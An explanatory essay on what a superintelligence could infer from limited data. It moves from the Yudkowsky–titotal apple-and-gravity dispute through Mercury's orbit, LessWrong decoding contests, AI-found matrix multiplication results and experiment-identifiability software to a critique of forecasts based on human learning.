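Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky's passage to mean that a superintelligence would assign a high probability to Newton's gravity after seeing three frames of an apple, and a fairly high probability to general relativity after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. He mentions another reading, in which the superintelligence comes up with the equations while playing with mathematics, but he thinks Yudkowsky's wording implies more. Yudkowsky's claim lies between these two readings.

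Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by only about one part in a billion. The two theories therefore give almost exactly the same probability to any three video frames of the fall. By Bayes' rule, the frames would give a superintelligence almost no reason to favour one theory over the other, though it could have general relativity among its hypotheses, as Yudkowsky says.

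General relativity's place on the list would then depend on how simple it is. One reader argued that it might be simpler than Newton's theory to a mind that found curved space as familiar as people find flat space. Programs for simulating an apple are much longer under general relativity, but the reader thought program length was the wrong comparison, because a short equation can be very hard to solve. titotal granted that general relativity was the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, including the behaviour of light, but three pictures of an apple contain hardly any of that information.

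Another reader pointed out that a complete hypothesis has to explain the pixels as well as the physics. It must include a camera on a planet that has apples. Describing that setting may take many more bits than describing the laws, so an ideal learner might prefer worse laws with a simpler account of the camera. The footage may also be fake. titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, and the programs that drew them used neither theory of gravity.

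Evidence that does favour Einstein comes from the planet Mercury, whose orbit slowly rotates. Newton's theory explains most of the rotation by the pull of the other planets. General relativity adds an extra angle for every orbit,

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this is about 0.10 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. titotal gives the figure as 38, which was the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859.

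Einstein explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1915, 56 years after its discovery. A mind that was already considering general relativity could have used the evidence at once. Einstein also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, but astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to photograph stars close to the Sun, which they did in 1919. A superintelligence might have almost eliminated the first delay. It would still have had to wait for an eclipse to test the prediction this way, though it might have thought of another test.

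### Alien messages in practice

In June 2022 a member of the forum LessWrong turned the story into a contest. Participants had two weeks to find a short program that would generate a file supposedly from aliens, and they did it in two days.

The file contained 2,095 numbers. The program that generated them starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and works through the list from the beginning, taking the next two numbers, x and y. If either is above 2 or below −2, the program adds x/2 to the end of the list and moves forward one place. Otherwise it adds three numbers,

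xy + 1, x − y and y − x,

and moves forward two places. The fourth and fifth numbers are therefore 0.65 and 1.05, and the next three are 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

Several people contributed to the solution. One read the file in blocks of eight bytes, as computers usually store decimal numbers, and found that all the values lay between about −4 and 4. Others saw that many numbers came just before their own negatives, and the eventual winner noticed that some were half of an earlier number. The winner's program reproduced the file exactly in under 20 lines. An ordinary zip program had only reduced it to 59% of its size.

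The contest showed that people can find a hidden rule from very little data, but it was easier than the task in the story. The numbers were in a standard human format, and several participants complained about this. The file also recorded every step of the process, whereas a real observer usually gets a few measurements from a much larger system. The organiser agreed with both criticisms and pointed out that using a cryptographic random number generator would have made the task nearly impossible.

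Someone who doubted that people could decode unfamiliar files then set a different test, with a picture stored the way an alien camera might have recorded it. A participant soon recovered the picture, which showed a piece of the metal bismuth, and worked out the error-checking bits, the colour filter and the random noise that the test's author had added. The participant's shortest description of the picture data took about 712,000 bytes, of which about 465,000 (65%) recorded the noise. The description contained nothing about the shape of the bismuth or how light reflects from it, so the participant had fully decoded the message without learning any physics from it.

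The organiser of the first contest also wrote a harder sequel, *Challenge*. Its program was about as long as the first contest's and used only whole-number arithmetic, basic logic and lists. It took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop, and he said he would be "shocked if anyone solved this one". As of May 2024 nobody had posted a solution there, and he had not revealed the program.

This is weak evidence that the puzzle was too hard for people, since many had used up their enthusiasm on the first contest. But the author's explanation is plausible. In the first file, every number was a simple function of one or two earlier ones, so participants could discover the rule piece by piece. They could not do this with the second file. Testing a million complete guesses at ten minutes each would take 19 years. Working a hundred times faster would reduce this to 69 days. If the file contains enough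 information to identify a short program, a more powerful learner could find that program without further data.

People took longer to decode a mock alien signal that a European spacecraft sent from Mars in May 2023 as part of an art project. Slashdot, quoting the European Space Agency, reports that 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. A father and daughter deciphered it after a year. The message was an image of five amino acids, made of white dots.

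### Knowledge from computation alone

Some knowledge requires no new observations. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and by 2026 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers that must be written down. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes mathematicians' hopes of reaching 2, and says that opinions about this depend on a sense of how the world should be.

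In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof, written by one of its models, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the long-standing conjecture that people can multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write them down, which is false if the exponent is 9/4. With that exponent, doubling the size of two large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8 using the best possible method, compared with 4 if the exponent were 2. The school method multiplies the work by 8.

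The answer follows from the definition of matrix multiplication, so a learner with unlimited computing power would have known it without observing anything. Limits on how much information each observation provides therefore don't apply to this kind of knowledge.

Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2, so they could not have predicted a stronger agent's answer just from knowing it would be right. They could still check and study the result. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and the computer scientist Amir Shpilka soon wrote an explanation with an explicit algorithm (*Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*, 2026). For the complete result, the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt OpenAI's computer-checkable proof and ran it through two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

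People may overlook what a stronger agent has found. While working toward its main result, an OpenAI model proved a lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that this settled a separate question that had been open since the 1970s, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

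Computation can also reveal facts about the past if people already have the right data. The National Security Agency supplied "seed" numbers for an American cryptography standard adopted in 2000 but didn't say where they came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An agency employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding it.

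Each seed is 160 bits long and looks random. Suppose a searcher guesses that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, and tries a thousand generators, starting each one at every second of a ten-year period. That takes about 3 × 10¹¹ attempts, which a computer can manage. The chance that any of them would match a given seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶, so a single match with a published seed would be enough to confirm the guess. But if the seeds did come from such a generator, someone who tested only phrases would never find it, however many seeds they had.

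Finding out what the CRISPR-like system in virus DNA does, on the other hand, will probably take laboratory experiments.

### Asking whether an experiment can give the answer

A learner that stops making progress needs to know whether to think harder or collect different data. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a system that tries to calculate this. Language models propose theories and experiments, and ordinary software then returns one of three results: the data are already sufficient, another experiment of the same kind may help, or no experiment of that kind can help. In the first case the agent should keep searching for the right theory, and in the third it has to try a different kind of experiment.

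The software considers how each predicted measurement would change if each unknown quantity changed slightly. For measurements f₁, f₂, … and unknowns θ₁, θ₂, …, it fills a table with the rates of change

Sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ.

If the unknowns can change together in a way that leaves every prediction the same, the learner can't determine from the measurements which values are right.

One of their examples is a circuit in which a battery charges a capacitor through a resistor. If x is the charge, V the voltage, C the capacitance and R the resistance, the charge changes at the rate

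dx/dt = (V − x/C) / R.

Suppose V = 6, C = 2 and R = 3. Starting from zero, the charge at first grows by 2 units a second and eventually levels off at 12. With V = 12, C = 1 and R = 6, the charge follows the same curve. An agent that can only choose the starting charge and watch it change can never tell the two circuits apart, whatever starting charge it chooses. A voltmeter on the battery would let it do so immediately.

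Doctors have a similar problem when they give a drug by mouth and measure its level in the blood. A low level may mean that the body absorbed little of the drug or that it spread through a large volume. More blood samples don't show which explanation is right, but an injection into a vein does, because then all of the drug enters the blood. The software recommended this injection, which pharmacologists already use.

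Shetty and Braga-Neto checked 62 systems from a collection of equations that other researchers use to test AI scientists. In 60 of them, the first set of measurements was enough to determine the unknowns. One more needed a different starting point, and no permitted experiment could settle the last, the circuit. An agent that got stuck on most of these systems would therefore be held back by its own limitations rather than by a lack of suitable data. But the measurements were free of noise and showed everything that was changing, so a lack of suitable data will probably be the obstacle more often in real experiments.

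They also tested the idea in an invented universe where two bodies carry hidden charges. The charges affect the motion only through their product, so bodies with charges of 1 and 1 move exactly like bodies with charges of 2 and 0.5. An agent needs to see several pairs with different charges to tell the effect of the charges from a constant of nature. Agents that saw several pairs discovered both the simpler laws and the need for a hidden property in all eight runs, while agents that saw a single pair did so in one run of eight.

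Much of this difference may be due to the help that the successful agents received. They were told in their instructions that the bodies differed in some unobserved property, and they had extra tools for fitting equations. Without the tools, only two runs in eight got as far. The runs also shared some notes, so they were not fully independent. The experiment shows that the agents could find the property when the data allowed it and the instructions pointed to it, but not that they would have thought of it by themselves.

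People can make the opposite mistake and expect an agent to know something that its experiments could never reveal. In another collection of invented worlds, Shetty and Braga-Neto found two where a top mark required the agent to choose between two mathematically equivalent descriptions of a force, which no experiment could tell apart. AI models predicted the motion accurately in 15 cases in these two worlds, and got a failing grade for their explanation in all 15. In worlds without this problem, accurate models failed in 5 cases out of 9. Someone who saw only the grades might have concluded that the models didn't understand what they could predict.

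A finding that no experiment can help applies only to the kinds of experiment on the list. Shetty and Braga-Neto warn that if the list is too narrow, the software will report that nothing can help when a broader list would have included something that could. Forecasts about a superintelligence have the same limit. Showing that it couldn't learn a fact from a webcam doesn't show that it couldn't learn the fact at all, because it might be able to build or borrow a better instrument.

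### Forecasts based on human learning

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI, argues that data limit every kind of intelligence. It attributes human success mostly to copying what others have already discovered. The Romans and their successors used clumsy numerals for over a thousand years, though they were no less intelligent than the people who later adopted better ones. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit knew how to live. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, overtook centuries of human experience in a few days, but the essay treats this as a special case because the rules of Go are known exactly, so the program could simulate as many games as it needed. No such simulator exists for the world as a whole. The essay concludes that a superintelligence would have to fail conspicuously before it succeeded at something new, such as taking over the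 world.

The premise is sound, because a simulator contains only the physics its makers put into it, and a learner that practised on titotal's animated apple would never discover gravity. But the conclusion also depends on assumptions about how many attempts a superintelligence would need, whether it could learn from others' attempts, and whether anyone would notice its failures. The essay bases these assumptions on how humans learn.

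Several of the essay's own examples don't support its claims. Inventing a better way of writing numbers requires an idea rather than an observation, and so does putting wheels on a suitcase, which the essay says even Einstein didn't think of. The starving explorers lacked knowledge that their neighbours already had. A superintelligence that was better at having ideas and had read everything people had written would have less trouble with both kinds of problem. It could also run many copies of itself and pool what they learned, while a person has one lifetime and can pass on only part of what they learn.

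The essay describes a choice between having the next fifty years of research papers now and having an IQ of 200. In experimental science, the papers would probably be more useful because they would contain results that nobody can yet deduce. In mathematics, a sufficiently capable mind could write the papers itself.

Forecasts about what a superintelligence could learn therefore have very different foundations:

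| Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|
| It couldn't choose between Newton and Einstein from webcam footage of apples | The theories predict the same footage, so this holds for every learner |
| It couldn't read a message encrypted with a one-time pad without the pad | Every message of that length fits equally well, so this holds for every learner |
| It couldn't break a good modern cipher | An unproved assumption about what computers can do quickly |
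| It would need about as many experiments as human scientists | How humans have learned |
| It would have to fail visibly before it succeeded | How humans have learned |
| It would work out most of physics from a few images | The gap between human learning and the theoretical limit, which need not close |

Waiting times are harder to classify. Directly testing whether an implant will last ten years in the body takes ten years, even for a superintelligence. But engineers can already age many materials quickly by heating them, and the results are reliable if they know how heat affects the material. A superintelligence might find such shortcuts more often, or work out the answer from existing records of similar materials. If the material wore out through a process nobody had observed, the shortcut might give the wrong answer, and the superintelligence might not find out until an implant failed.
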